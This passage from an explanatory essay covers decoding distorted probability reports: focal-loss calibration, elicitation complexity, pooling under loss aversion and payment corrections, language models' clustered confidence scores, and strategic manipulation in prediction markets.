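where γ is a number that the programmer chooses. With γ = 0 it is the ordinary loss. With a larger γ, the extra factor reduces the loss on images the classifier already gets right with a high score, so training concentrates on the difficult ones. This is useful when some labels are much rarer than others. But the classifier also gains less from raising a score that is already high, so the scores that minimize the loss are usually too cautious. When there are only two labels, they are always closer to 50–50 than the true probabilities, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. With many labels they can also be too confident, though never when the top score is above 0.5.

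Working back to the true probability takes one function:

h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) × v log v]

With two labels, a score of q means a true probability of

p = h(q) / [h(q) + h(1 − q)]

With more labels, the denominator is the sum of h over all the scores. The formula comes from minimizing the expected loss. If q rises slightly, the loss falls at a rate of 1/h(q) when the label is correct and rises at a rate of 1/h(1 − q) when it isn't. These effects balance on average at the best score, so p/h(q) = (1 − p)/h(1 − q), and solving for p gives the formula.

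For example, if γ = 2 and the score is 0.7, then h(0.7) is about 2.92 and h(0.3) is about 0.30, so the true probability is 2.92/3.22, or about 0.91. Other scores give the following probabilities:

| Score when γ = 2 | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.997 |

When a classifier gives a label a score of 0.9, its underlying probability for that label is therefore close to 1. Near a score of 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the score becomes an error of about 0.025 in the inferred probability, but near 0.9 the same error barely changes it.

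The correction needs no extra data and never changes which label ranks highest. But some losses have no such correction, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the example of the hinge loss, which is used in classifiers called support vector machines. No function can recover a probability from the best score under that loss.

The formula assumes that training has found the scores that minimize the expected loss. In a small artificial problem with three labels and known true probabilities, the corrected scores matched those probabilities almost perfectly. Temperature scaling brought the scores closer but left a large gap. The researchers then trained image classifiers of several sizes on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The correction greatly reduced the gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy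 on the house numbers, but widened it on CIFAR10 for a large network with ordinary training.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues suspected that the large network had overfitted. The training data labels each picture with complete certainty, so a network that fits the data too closely becomes overconfident. The focal loss makes the network less confident, which partly offsets this error. Correcting only for the focal loss removes that offset and leaves the network overconfident. In line with this, the correction worked less well with larger networks on CIFAR10, and even less well when the researchers kept only a tenth of the training pictures. It helped on both datasets when they used label smoothing, a training method that replaces the completely certain labels with slightly less certain ones.

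The main risk of taking a report function from theory is that the correction can make a real classifier's probabilities worse, because the formula describes a perfectly trained one. Offerman and colleagues avoided this risk by measuring what people actually did.

### Computing a quantity from other reports

Sometimes no reward can make the desired quantity the best report, but the reader can calculate it from honest reports of other quantities. The standard example is the variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean.

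Suppose a company wants to know how uncertain a manager is about next month's sales. One manager is sure that sales will be 0, and another is sure that they will be 10. Both beliefs have a variance of 0, so a reward that elicits variances must make "0" the best report for both managers. A third manager thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely. For any report, the third manager's expected reward is halfway between what the first two would expect, so "0" is the third manager's best report too. But the variance of the third manager's belief is 25. No reward based on the report and the outcome can get all three managers to report their variance truthfully.

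Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, describe the way around this. Quadratic scores can elicit both the average outcome and the average of its square, and the variance is the second number minus the square of the first:

variance = E[Y²] − (E[Y])²

The uncertain manager reports an average of 5 and an average square of 50, and the company calculates 50 − 25 = 25. Frongillo and Kash use the term "elicitation complexity" for the smallest number of reports from which a reader can work out a quantity. For the variance, this number is two. (They have to restrict which reports count, since in theory a single number with endless digits could encode everything the manager believes.)

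The calculation is exact, but it can be very sensitive to errors. If a manager expects sales to average 100 with a variance of 4, the expected square of sales is 10,004. Overstating the average by 0.1 makes the calculated variance about −16, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

For some quantities, no finite number of such reports is enough. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved this for the mode, the most likely value, of a quantity that varies continuously. Their result covers "identifiable" reports, which include averages, percentiles and most other common statistics. For any fixed number of these reports, they consider a probability curve that has more bumps than there are reports, with all the bumps nearly the same height. With that many bumps, it is possible to adjust the heights until a different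 bump is the tallest, which moves the mode, while keeping every report the same.

### The objection that a report fits many beliefs

All these methods rely on knowing something about how the reporter responds to the reward. Critics argue that observation alone can't provide that knowledge. The argument goes like this:

1. A reader sees what a reporter says or does, but never the belief itself.
2. What the reporter says depends on what it wants as well as what it believes.
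3. Many different combinations of beliefs and wants lead to the same report.
4. So the reader can't work out the belief from the report.

The third claim is much stronger than it sounds, because people with different beliefs can give the same report. Suppose we ask a homeowner for the probability that their house will burn down this year, and pay them with chances of a cash prize under the binarized quadratic rule. The homeowner believes the probability is 10%, but money would be worth three times as much to them after a fire. Their best report multiplies the odds by three, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, so they report 25%. Someone who believes the probability is 25%, and to whom money is worth the same with or without a fire, would also report 25%.

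Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. A choice between bets depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of money in that outcome. Tsakas explains that one can substitute any other belief short of certainty and rescale those values so that every product stays the same. The two homeowners would therefore make identical choices between any bets on the fire.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behavior alone can't separate a person's aims from their errors. For example, a forecaster who inflates numbers to look bold and one who tries to be accurate but overestimates could both give numbers that are always 20 points too high.

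Researchers sometimes know what the right belief is, as they do with dice. Comparing that belief with a person's report shows the combined effect of the person's wants and errors, and decoding doesn't require separating the two. If a forecaster reports 90% whenever the dice give 70%, a reader can subtract 20 points without knowing whether wants or errors raised the number.

This reply works for the dice, but it assumes that the same wants and errors distort reports when nobody knows the right belief. That assumption fails for the homeowner. Money is worth the same to them whatever the dice show, so they would report every dice probability truthfully. A researcher would conclude that their reports need no correction and would accept the 25% for a fire. Checking whether the probabilities add up wouldn't expose the mistake, because the homeowner would give "no fire" 75%.

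Calibration questions therefore need to share whatever causes the distortion. If the distortion comes from caution about money, questions about dice rolls with the same prizes are enough. If it comes from a stake in the event itself, the researcher needs events in which the reporter has a similar stake and the right belief is known, which are much harder to find.

Where there are none, Tsakas's coin-toss test can still show the direction of the distortion. With a free sprinkler system instead of the campaign donation, the homeowner would choose the toss that gives exactly one of the two, because the prize is worth more to them when a fire is more likely. This shows that 25% is too high, but not by how much.

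## When different beliefs produce the same report

The homeowner's report misled a reader who didn't know the homeowner had a stake in a fire. Pooling occurs when one reporter gives the same report for different beliefs. Even a reader who knows the report function exactly can't tell from the report alone which of those beliefs the reporter holds.

### Why decoding can't undo pooling

Suppose a forecaster reports 1 both when they think an event has a 0.8 probability and when they think it has a 0.9 probability. A decoding rule that estimates the belief from the report receives a 1 in both cases, so it returns the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them. Making the rule more complicated or adding randomness doesn't help, because it would still return each estimate with the same probability in both cases.

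Information theory extends this argument to noisy reports. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the belief, Y the report and Z the reader's estimate. We can add up what Y and Z together reveal about X in either order:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z)

The term I(X;Z | Y) is what the estimate reveals to someone who already has the report. It is zero, because the reader worked out the estimate from the report alone. The term I(X;Y | Z) can't be negative, so

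I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality. In the words of the lecture notes *Properties of Information Measures 2*, "further processing cannot increase mutual information".

For example, suppose the forecaster with a bonus of 0.4 is equally likely to believe 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9. Identifying the belief takes 2 bits, but the corresponding reports are 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1, which carry only 1.5 bits. The reader can recover the belief exactly from a report of 0.3 or 0.7, but after a report of 1, which occurs half the time, 0.8 and 0.9 are equally likely.

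A pooled report still narrows the belief to a range. A report of 1 shows that the belief is at least 80%, which is enough for the mayor if the ceremony moves indoors whenever the chance of rain exceeds 60%. It isn't enough if the ceremony moves only above 85%, because the belief could be on either side of that threshold.

Past records might show that a report of 1 means a 90% chance of rain on average, but that average depends on the mix of days. In a rainy month, the forecaster is nearly certain of rain more often, so 90% will be too low on average, and no individual report of 1 will reveal the change.

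### Caps, flat responses and coarse questions

In the bonus example, pooling comes from a cap. The forecaster would go above 1 if the scale allowed it.

Pooling can also come from a coarse question. If a quiz awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a student who is 51% sure of an answer and a student who is 99% sure will both give it, and neither can show how sure they are. Training a language model on accuracy alone has the same effect. Researchers sometimes accept pooling deliberately. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India that asked people how likely they were to reach certain ages. To make the questions easier, the researchers had people answer by putting up to 10 beans on a plate, so someone who believed 46% and someone who believed 54% would both put down five.

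The remaining source is a flat best response, where the reporter does best by giving the same answer for a range of beliefs even though the scale allows different answers. Unlike blurring a report to influence its readers, this can happen when the reporter cares only about the payment.

In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) use loss aversion to explain why people report 50% so often. Many people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 50% earns a sure payment, and any other report risks earning less. In Offerman and Palley's model, people compare what they receive with what they expected, so even a positive payment can feel like a loss.

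Suppose losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, roughly the average of four published estimates that range from 1.58 to 3.18. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance considers raising their report from 50% to 51%. The amount they would gain if the event happens is almost exactly the amount they would lose if it doesn't. The possible gain has a weight of 0.7, but the possible loss has a weight of 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72, so they stay at 50%.

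More generally, if losses count λ times as much as gains, the simplest version of the model predicts a report of 50% for every belief from

1/(λ + 1) to λ/(λ + 1)

With λ = 2.4, people report 50% for any belief from 29% to 71%. Outside that range, their reports understate the odds of the more likely outcome by a factor of 2.4, so a belief of 90% leads to a report of 79%.

The square-root analyst also shifted their reports toward 50%, but reported exactly 50% only when they believed it. That analyst values very small gains and losses almost equally, so they benefit from reporting slightly above or below 50% whenever one outcome is even slightly more likely. A loss-averse person weighs even very small losses more heavily than equal gains.

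### Shrinking the losses

Offerman and Palley propose changing the payment. They keep the sure payment for a report of 50% and divide every shortfall below it by a number L. If L equals λ, this reduction exactly offsets the extra weight that people give to losses. In the simplest version of the model, people then report their beliefs truthfully and no decoding is necessary.

If L is too small, the flat region shrinks but doesn't disappear. With λ = 2.4 and L = 1.5, beliefs from 38% to 62% still lead to a report of 50%. If L is too large, people exaggerate. For example, if the researcher divides losses by 3.7 for someone who isn't loss averse, that person will report 85% when they believe 60%.

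In the full model, people also become less sensitive as gains and losses grow, and they give small probabilities too much weight. Using typical published values for all of these effects, Offerman and Palley calculated that the best single correction for the general population was L = 3.7.

They tested it on 183 students at the University of Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 0 to 100, and participants reported the probability that it would fall between 0 and some limit, such as 45, so the correct probability was always known. Participants could scroll through a table of payments before choosing a report, and they got no feedback between rounds. The researchers paid them for one random round.

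A report of 50% always paid €12. Under the ordinary rule, a report of 70% paid €13.92 if the number fell in the range and €9.12 if it didn't. With L = 3.7, the lower payment rose to €11.22.

The researchers assigned 45 people to the ordinary rule, 42 to a medium correction of L = 1.5 and 46 to the large correction of L = 3.7. The other 50 received individual corrections. Before the main task, each of them chose one of 12 coin tosses, which ranged from a risky one paying €24.25 or €3.00 to a safe one paying €8.93 either way. The researchers estimated each person's loss aversion from that choice and set L to match.

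| Correction | Average error (points) | Reports of exactly 50% | Reports of exactly 50% when the truth was about 45% or 55% | Average pull toward 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 39.8% | 62.2% | 12.0 |
| Medium, L = 1.5 | 8.5 | 23.5% | 39.3% | 5.7 |
| Large, L = 3.7 | 7.9 | 10.1% | 22.8% | −1.0 |
| Individual | 9.4 | 16.0% | 24.0% | 3.9 |

If everyone had reported truthfully, only 5% of reports would have been 50%. The large correction came closest to this and removed the average pull toward the middle. All three corrections significantly reduced the average error, but the differences in error among them were too small to distinguish from chance.

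The ordinary rule looked accurate when the true probability was near 50%, because people who always say 50% are nearly right there. It did much worse when the true probability was below about 35% or above about 65%. A reader who doesn't know the true probability can't tell which case applies. Some participants' reports barely followed the true probabilities. Under the ordinary rule, 20% of participants had a rank correlation of 0.5 or lower between their reports and the true probabilities, compared with 2.2% under the large correction.

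Even the large correction left an average error of 7.9 points with almost no average bias, so people were still making sizable mistakes in both directions. Some of this error may come from giving everyone the same L, which is too high for some people and too low for others. But the individual corrections, which should have fixed that problem, did no better than the uniform ones.

Offerman and Palley suggest that a single choice between coin tosses may not measure loss aversion precisely enough. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, argue that a related method, in which people accept or reject gambles, can't measure it accurately. The individual corrections were also smaller than the general correction of 3.7, averaging about 2.9 based on how many people chose each coin toss, because the individual method ignored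 other features of the model that had raised the general correction. The smaller corrections could explain why some pull toward 50% remained.

The experiment is good evidence that a payment change can eliminate most pooling without measuring each person first. But the participants were students who had no stake in the outcome, and the questions gave them everything they needed to calculate the probability. The right value of L may differ in other groups. Even among these students, 14% of those who chose a coin toss picked the riskiest one, as someone with little or no loss aversion would. A correction of 3.7 would lead them to exaggerate their reports.

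### Changing the payment, then decoding

In *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) change the payment just enough to make the report function one-to-one, then decode the remaining distortion.

One explanation for reports of 50% is that many people are pessimistic, meaning they give extra weight to whichever outcome pays them less. Under the quadratic rule, reporting a chance of rain above 50% pays less if it stays dry, and reporting one below 50% pays less if it rains. A pessimist therefore gives extra weight to dry weather when considering a higher report and to rain when considering a lower one. Both look worse than 50%, so the pessimist reports 50%.

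The solution is to add a constant to the payment for rain, large enough that rain never pays less than dry weather. If the original payments are 1 − (1 − r)² for rain and 1 − r² for no rain, adding 1 is enough:

Payment if it rains: 2 − (1 − r)²

Payment if it doesn't: 1 − r²

A report of 0 now pays 1 whether or not it rains, and any higher report pays more if it rains than if it stays dry. The added 1 doesn't depend on the report, so someone who cares only about the average payment still does best by telling the truth. A pessimist still puts extra weight on dry weather, but now does so whatever they report. Because this weighting no longer changes at 50%, they no longer have a reason to stop there.

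Here are the best reports of a pessimist who treats the odds of the better-paid outcome as 2.4 times lower than they are:

| Belief | Report under the ordinary rule | Report after adding the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Under the new payment, each belief leads to a different report, so the researcher can decode the reports with dice questions, as Offerman and colleagues did. If a person reports 29% for rain and also for a dice outcome with a 50% chance, the researcher concludes that they believe the chance of rain is 50%.

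The new reports can be further from people's beliefs than the old ones. A person who believes 50% used to report 50% and now reports 29%. Anyone who takes the new reports literally may therefore be worse off, and the method helps only if somebody decodes them. The logarithmic score had a similar effect on the forecaster with a bonus, whose reports stayed distorted but became decodable.

Kothiyal and colleagues' method works with any bounded score, but not with the logarithmic one. Under that score, the payment for rain after a report of 0 is minus infinity, so adding a constant can't raise it above the payment for dry weather. The method also needs a fairly dense set of calibration questions for each person, whereas the large correction in Offerman and Palley's experiment needed only a new payment table. Kothiyal and colleagues prove their result but don't test it on people, so their paper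 doesn't show whether adding a constant would stop people from reporting 50%.

*Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) divides the correction differently between payment and decoding, and its method also covers questions with more than two possible outcomes. The payer first adjusts the payment to how the reporter values money. Reporters who give some outcomes too much weight will still misreport, so the payer measures those weights using events with known probabilities, then uses them to recover the belief. The payer must know how the reporter values money before asking for any probabilities.

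### Reports that are almost the same

A report function can be one-to-one and still be nearly useless. Suppose a very cautious reporter's reports all lie between 45% and 55%. Rounded to whole percentages, they can take only 11 values, so many different beliefs produce the same rounded report. This is *near-pooling*, where reports from different beliefs differ by less than the rounding or noise.

Kothiyal and colleagues' method removes the flat part of the report function but leaves a shallow part. For the pessimist in the table, the slope near a belief of 0 is about 0.42, so decoding multiplies a small error in the report by about 2.4. Kothiyal and colleagues recommend avoiding shallow parts as well as flat ones, and leave finding the best payments for this to future research.

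Language models often give the same few numbers when asked how confident they are. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three it used most made up 78 to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 for 42.1% of its answers and was right on 85% of those.

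Reading Gemini's "100" as 79% would fix the average, but it wouldn't separate the answers that are almost certainly right from the doubtful ones. The reports also don't show whether the model had a range of beliefs and compressed them into one number, or was equally sure each time and often mistaken.

When Dai and Wang changed the scale, the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100, so a finer scale doesn't guarantee more informative reports. On a measure where 1 means that the confidence captures all the available information, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse for every model, as one would expect with so few options. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 also made the results worse, because the models still clustered near the top.

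Some newer models have the same problem. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In that range, its average confidence was about 98, and about 82% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its reports out more.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify an author by age. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, and was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence varied about as little, but it was significantly higher on wrong answers. Reports in a narrow range can therefore still carry some information, though a reader who took Gemini's higher confidence as a sign of a right answer would have been misled.

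### Getting the information from somewhere else

The data processing inequality applies to a reader who has only the report. Other evidence can separate beliefs that produce the same report if it depends on the belief in some way that the report doesn't capture.

Asking the same question again helps with noise, but not with true pooling. A loss-averse person who reports 50% when they believe 60% will report 50% every time. Asking for the chance that it *won't* rain doesn't help either, because they will report 50% for that too.

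Asking about a different event can help if the person's belief about that event falls outside the flat region. For someone whose losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, the flat region runs from 29% to 71%. The researcher could ask for the chance that it rains and a ten-sided die shows 1, 2, 3 or 4. Beliefs about rain of 30%, 50% and 70% then become 12%, 20% and 28%, all below the flat region. In the simplest version of the model, the best reports are about 25%, 38% and 48%, and the researcher can work back from them to the chance of rain. This assumes that people multiply the two chances correctly, which many would find hard.

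It may be easier to offer people a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize with a known chance, such as 60%. Someone who wants the prize should choose the option more likely to win it, however much they dislike losses. Each choice shows only whether they think rain is more or less likely than the known chance, but seven choices with well-chosen chances are enough to locate their belief to within a percentage point. Offerman and Palley describe a procedure by the economist Edi Karni that applies this idea using a single report and a random number. They also note that people in experiments have struggled to understand such procedures.

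Users can ask a language model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This can reveal doubt even if the model states a confidence of 95 every time. But a model can also repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight answers per problem from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two of these models could answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, and Althoubi compared the two modes on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model had reasoned. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The models were also wrong less often when they reasoned, so agreement is still some evidence, but weaker than it looks. The figures may differ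 for the largest models.

Response times might also help distinguish beliefs that produce the same answer. A student who is 51% sure may hesitate longer than one who is 99% sure, even though they give the same answer. For a language model, the closest equivalent is the length of its written reasoning. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on all four benchmarks tested, the reasoning for the typical wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as for the typical right one. But the lengths overlapped too much to tell whether a single answer was right.

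Output length may indicate different things in different settings. According to *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five reasoning models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. People and models differed in whether their longer attempts tended to succeed. In the best case in Althoubi's experiments, ranking answers by length placed right ones above wrong ones 96.5% of the time. But a combination of six signals, fitted on one set of mathematics problems, was no use on other benchmarks. Even within the same model, one signal, a higher probability of the model giving its own answer, predicted that the answer was right when reasoning was off and wrong when reasoning was on.

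Agreement between answers and the length of the reasoning also predict whether an answer is correct, but that doesn't show what the model believes. A confident mistake can come with short reasoning and eight matching answers. The model's internal activations may hold information that never reaches the report, but reading them requires access to the model itself.

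## When the reporter cares how the report is read

The forecasters in the bonus example earned more for stating a high number, however the reader interpreted it, so a reader could decode their reports without affecting what they said. That changes if the reward depends on what the reader concludes. A forecaster who wants the mayor to expect rain gains nothing from an exaggeration that the mayor corrects for.

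Building the decoding into a payment doesn't always cause trouble, though. Done in one particular way, it makes truthful reporting a best choice.

### Moving the decoding into the payment

Suppose a payer knows that a reporter with belief p reports R(p) under the current reward. The payer can decode that report, or can instead announce a new rule that pays a reporter who states belief q whatever the old rule paid for a report of R(q).

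Stating q under the new rule earns what reporting R(q) earned under the old one. The reporter's best report under the old rule was R(p), and stating p now earns the same payment. No other statement can earn more on average, so the truth is now a best report. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

Liu and Saona credit the principle to Myerson and point out that it also works for people who dislike risk, because the new rule pays them what the old one did in every outcome. The cautious analyst who used to report 0.69 when she believed 0.75 can now report 0.75 and receive what 0.69 used to pay, roughly 90 if the project succeeds and 52 if it fails.

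In the example with a bonus of 0.4, a belief q below 0.8 led to a report of q + 0.2. Putting that report into the old reward gives

If it rains: −(q + 0.2 − 1)² + 0.4(q + 0.2) = −(1 − q)² + 0.44

If it stays dry: −(q + 0.2)² + 0.4(q + 0.2) = −q² + 0.04

This is the ordinary quadratic score plus an amount that doesn't depend on the forecaster's report. Over this range, decoding inside the payment has the same effect as removing the bonus.

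Under the old rule, a forecaster who believed 0.8 or more always reported 1, so every statement from 0.8 to 1 now earns 0.4 if it rains and −0.6 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 0.9 would earn the same by saying 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The truth is only tied for best, so the new rule gives the forecaster no reason to supply the information that the old reports lost. The payer could break the tie by adding a small amount of the ordinary quadratic score, but that would change the actual payments from those under the old rule.

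The payer has to know R, just as someone decoding the reports would. If the mayor thinks the bonus is 0.3 when it is 0.4, the forecaster's statements are 0.05 too high, the same error as when the mayor subtracted the wrong amount.

Asking for the belief alone works only if the belief is the only thing the payer doesn't know. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a flood before investing in barriers. Some scientists may own land that the barriers would devalue, and others may have ties to construction companies. To apply the revelation principle, the city would have to ask each scientist about their interests, their data, and what data they think the others have. Wüthrich and his coauthors consider this unrealistic.

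### A bonus on the decoded value

Now suppose the forecaster's bonus is 0.4 times the belief the reader infers, instead of 0.4 times the report. The quadratic penalty still applies to the report. Beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reader subtracts 0.2 from every report below 1 and interprets a report of 1 as the average of the beliefs that lead to it.

The best report below 1 is still p + 0.2, because raising the report by 0.01 still raises the bonus by 0.004. But a report of 1 has become more attractive. A report just under 1 decodes to just under 0.8, while a report of exactly 1 decodes to the average of the pool, which is higher. Some forecasters with beliefs below 0.8 will therefore report 1 instead of p + 0.2.

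Let t be the lowest belief that leads to a report of 1. The average belief behind that report is then (1 + t)/2. A forecaster with belief t must be indifferent between reporting t + 0.2 and reporting 1. Leaving out the term −t(1 − t), which is the same for both, the two reports earn

Report t + 0.2: −0.04 + 0.4t

Report 1: −(1 − t)² + 0.4 × (1 + t)/2

Setting these equal and writing w = 1 − t for the width of the pool gives

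w² − 0.2w − 0.04 = 0

so w = 0.1 + √0.05, or about 0.32, and t is about 0.68. When the bonus depended on the report, the pool started at 0.80. It now covers 32% of beliefs instead of 20%, and the average squared error of the reader's estimates is more than four times as large.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7. If the forecaster reports 0.9, the reader will infer 0.7, and if the forecaster reports 1, the reader will infer 0.84. Compared with reporting 0.9, reporting 1 adds 0.05 to the penalty but 0.055 to the bonus, so the forecaster does better by reporting 1.

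The reader may not find this balance by recalibrating from past records. Suppose they first read 1 as 0.9, which was right under the old bonus. The pool then grows until it starts at 0.6, and the average belief behind a report of 1 in the records falls to 0.8. If the reader switches to 0.8, nobody below 0.8 gains by claiming certainty, so the pool shrinks back to its old size, the average returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. If the reader instead moves only halfway to the new average each time, the lower edge of the pool goes from 0.60 to 0.66 to 0.67 and settles near 0.68.

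### Exaggeration that deceives nobody

Below the pool, the forecaster exaggerates by 0.2 and the reader subtracts 0.2, so the forecaster gains nothing from exaggerating. But they can't simply stop, because if a forecaster who believes 0.5 reported 0.5, the reader would infer 0.3.

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) measure lying by how far a message is from the literal truth, and deception by how far the reader's conclusion is from what the sender believes. In this example, a forecaster who believes 0.5 and reports 0.7 is lying without deceiving anyone, whereas reporting 0.5 would be truthful but deceptive.

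In Kartik's model of costly lying, too, senders with low values exaggerate but still reveal what they know. Those with high values pool because the scale leaves them no room to exaggerate further, and raising the cost of lying shrinks this pool. According to *Private Languages* (2026), Caskey showed that limiting the penalty for lying can also make senders with low values pool.

When a scale has no top, senders with different information can all send different reports, but doing so can leave them worse off. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, which has such a scale, even a tiny penalty for lying makes the reports almost fully informative. As the penalty shrinks, though, the exaggeration and the sender's total loss from it grow without limit, so a sender who had the choice would probably refuse to report.

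The probability scale does have a top, but the logarithmic score, which prevented pooling under the original bonus, can also prevent it under the decoded one. With that score, there is an equilibrium in which every belief leads to a different report. (An equilibrium here means that the forecaster's reports are best given how the reader decodes them, and the reader's decoding is right given what the forecaster reports.)

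### A trader with a stake in the forecast

*Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem in a prediction market. Traders take turns changing a probability that everyone can see. Each receives the logarithmic score of their new probability minus that of the previous one. A trader with a single turn and no outside interests therefore does best by reporting the probability they believe.

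Suppose a health agency uses such a market to decide how much flu vaccine to buy. A vaccine manufacturer trades first, and a trader with no stake in the decision trades second. The manufacturer's profit outside the market rises with the market's final probability of a widespread flu.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the manufacturer has either strong evidence, which supports a probability of 0.64, or weak evidence, which supports 0.54. The second trader combines their own evidence with what they think the manufacturer has, and their final probability is 0.1 higher if they think the manufacturer's evidence is strong. If the outside profit equals the final probability, convincing the second trader that the evidence is strong raises that profit by 0.1.

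Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. If the second trader believed a report of 0.64, a manufacturer with weak evidence could make that report and lose only 0.021 in expected score.

But a manufacturer with weak evidence wouldn't go above about 0.747, even if that were certain to convince the second trader, because it would cost more than 0.1. With strong evidence, the manufacturer would go as high as 0.827, because exaggerating costs less when the true belief is higher. So in one equilibrium, the manufacturer reports 0.54 with weak evidence and 0.747 with strong evidence. The second trader reads 0.747 as 0.64 and learns everything the manufacturer knows. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*. Chen and colleagues compare it to a well-known model by Michael Spence, in which capable workers get an education that teaches them nothing useful, because less capable workers would find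 it too costly to get one.

A separating equilibrium exists in this market exactly when the highest report the manufacturer would make with strong evidence is at least as high as the highest it would make with weak evidence. This is always true if the two traders' evidence is independent, but it can fail if the manufacturer gains more from a successful bluff than from being believed when it tells the truth. In another of the paper's examples, a manufacturer with weak evidence is almost sure that the second trader has strong evidence, so a successful bluff would move the final probability from near 0 to near 1. A manufacturer with strong evidence expects the second trader to have weak evidence, so being believed would barely change the outcome. The manufacturer would report as high as about 0.63 with weak evidence but hardly above 0 with strong evidence, so it cannot use a report to prove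 that its evidence is strong.

Even when a separating equilibrium exists, the traders may end up in a *pooling equilibrium*, where different evidence can lead to the same report. In the first example, the manufacturer could report 0.64 whatever its evidence, and the second trader could ignore the report. The manufacturer has no reason to report a different number if the second trader would take that as a sign of weak evidence.

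Chen and colleagues argue that the separating equilibria are more natural, partly because they give the two traders the highest total payoff whenever the outside profit rises at a constant or increasing rate. But the manufacturer in the first example might prefer to pool, because its evidence is strong 90% of the time and the second trader knows this. Proving that the evidence is strong would raise the final probability by only 0.01 on average, and reporting 0.747 instead of 0.64 costs the manufacturer 0.028. Knowing the trader's incentives therefore makes full decoding possible but doesn't guarantee it.

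### Not knowing whether there is a stake

The problem is worse if the second trader doesn't know whether the first has a stake. A trader with strong evidence and no stake reports 0.64, because they gain nothing by exaggerating. A trader with weak evidence and a stake can also report 0.64, so the second trader can't tell whether the report is honest or a bluff.

Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium separates these two cases if the possible stake is large enough to make bluffing worthwhile. In the example, a stake about a fifth as large as the manufacturer's is enough. The result holds even if everyone knows the exact probability that the first trader has a stake.

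Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a more extreme manipulator, who has no information and doesn't care about losing money. They give the example of an assistant professor who wants a market to predict many citations for their paper before a tenure decision. The other trader ignores the manipulator's trade if they know about the manipulation. If they suspect nothing, the manipulator does best to imitate someone with the most favorable evidence possible. If they suspect manipulation but aren't sure, the manipulator may sometimes have to imitate someone with less favorable evidence, because a very high report would look suspicious.

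Real markets may be more robust than these models. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market, run by Hanson and others, in which half the traders earned more if prices were high. Everyone knew such traders existed but not who they were. The manipulators tried to push prices up, but the others accepted trades at lower prices, and the market stayed as accurate as before. However, the manipulators' extra pay depended on prices throughout the trading period, while the manufacturer's profit depends only on the final probability.

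When the scientists' stakes are unknown, changing the payment and decoding the reports can't fully solve the problem, even together. Wüthrich and colleagues allow the city to use any payment rule with a limited budget and any way of turning the scientists' reports into a decision, including one that corrects for exaggeration. They prove that for some combination of beliefs and stakes, the city will still decide differently than it would if it knew what the scientists believed. The only exception is a decision that ignores their beliefs.

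As with the original bonus, a slight exaggeration costs the reporter almost nothing but still benefits them. The unavoidable error is proportional to the total stakes divided by the budget. If the city invests in proportion to the scientists' average estimate, doubling the number of scientists halves the error.

Bribes are easier to counter than stakes the scientists already have. The more the city pays for accuracy, the more a construction company has to pay scientists to exaggerate. With a large enough budget, the city can make bribery unprofitable, and the scientists report truthfully.

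### Committing to a way of reading

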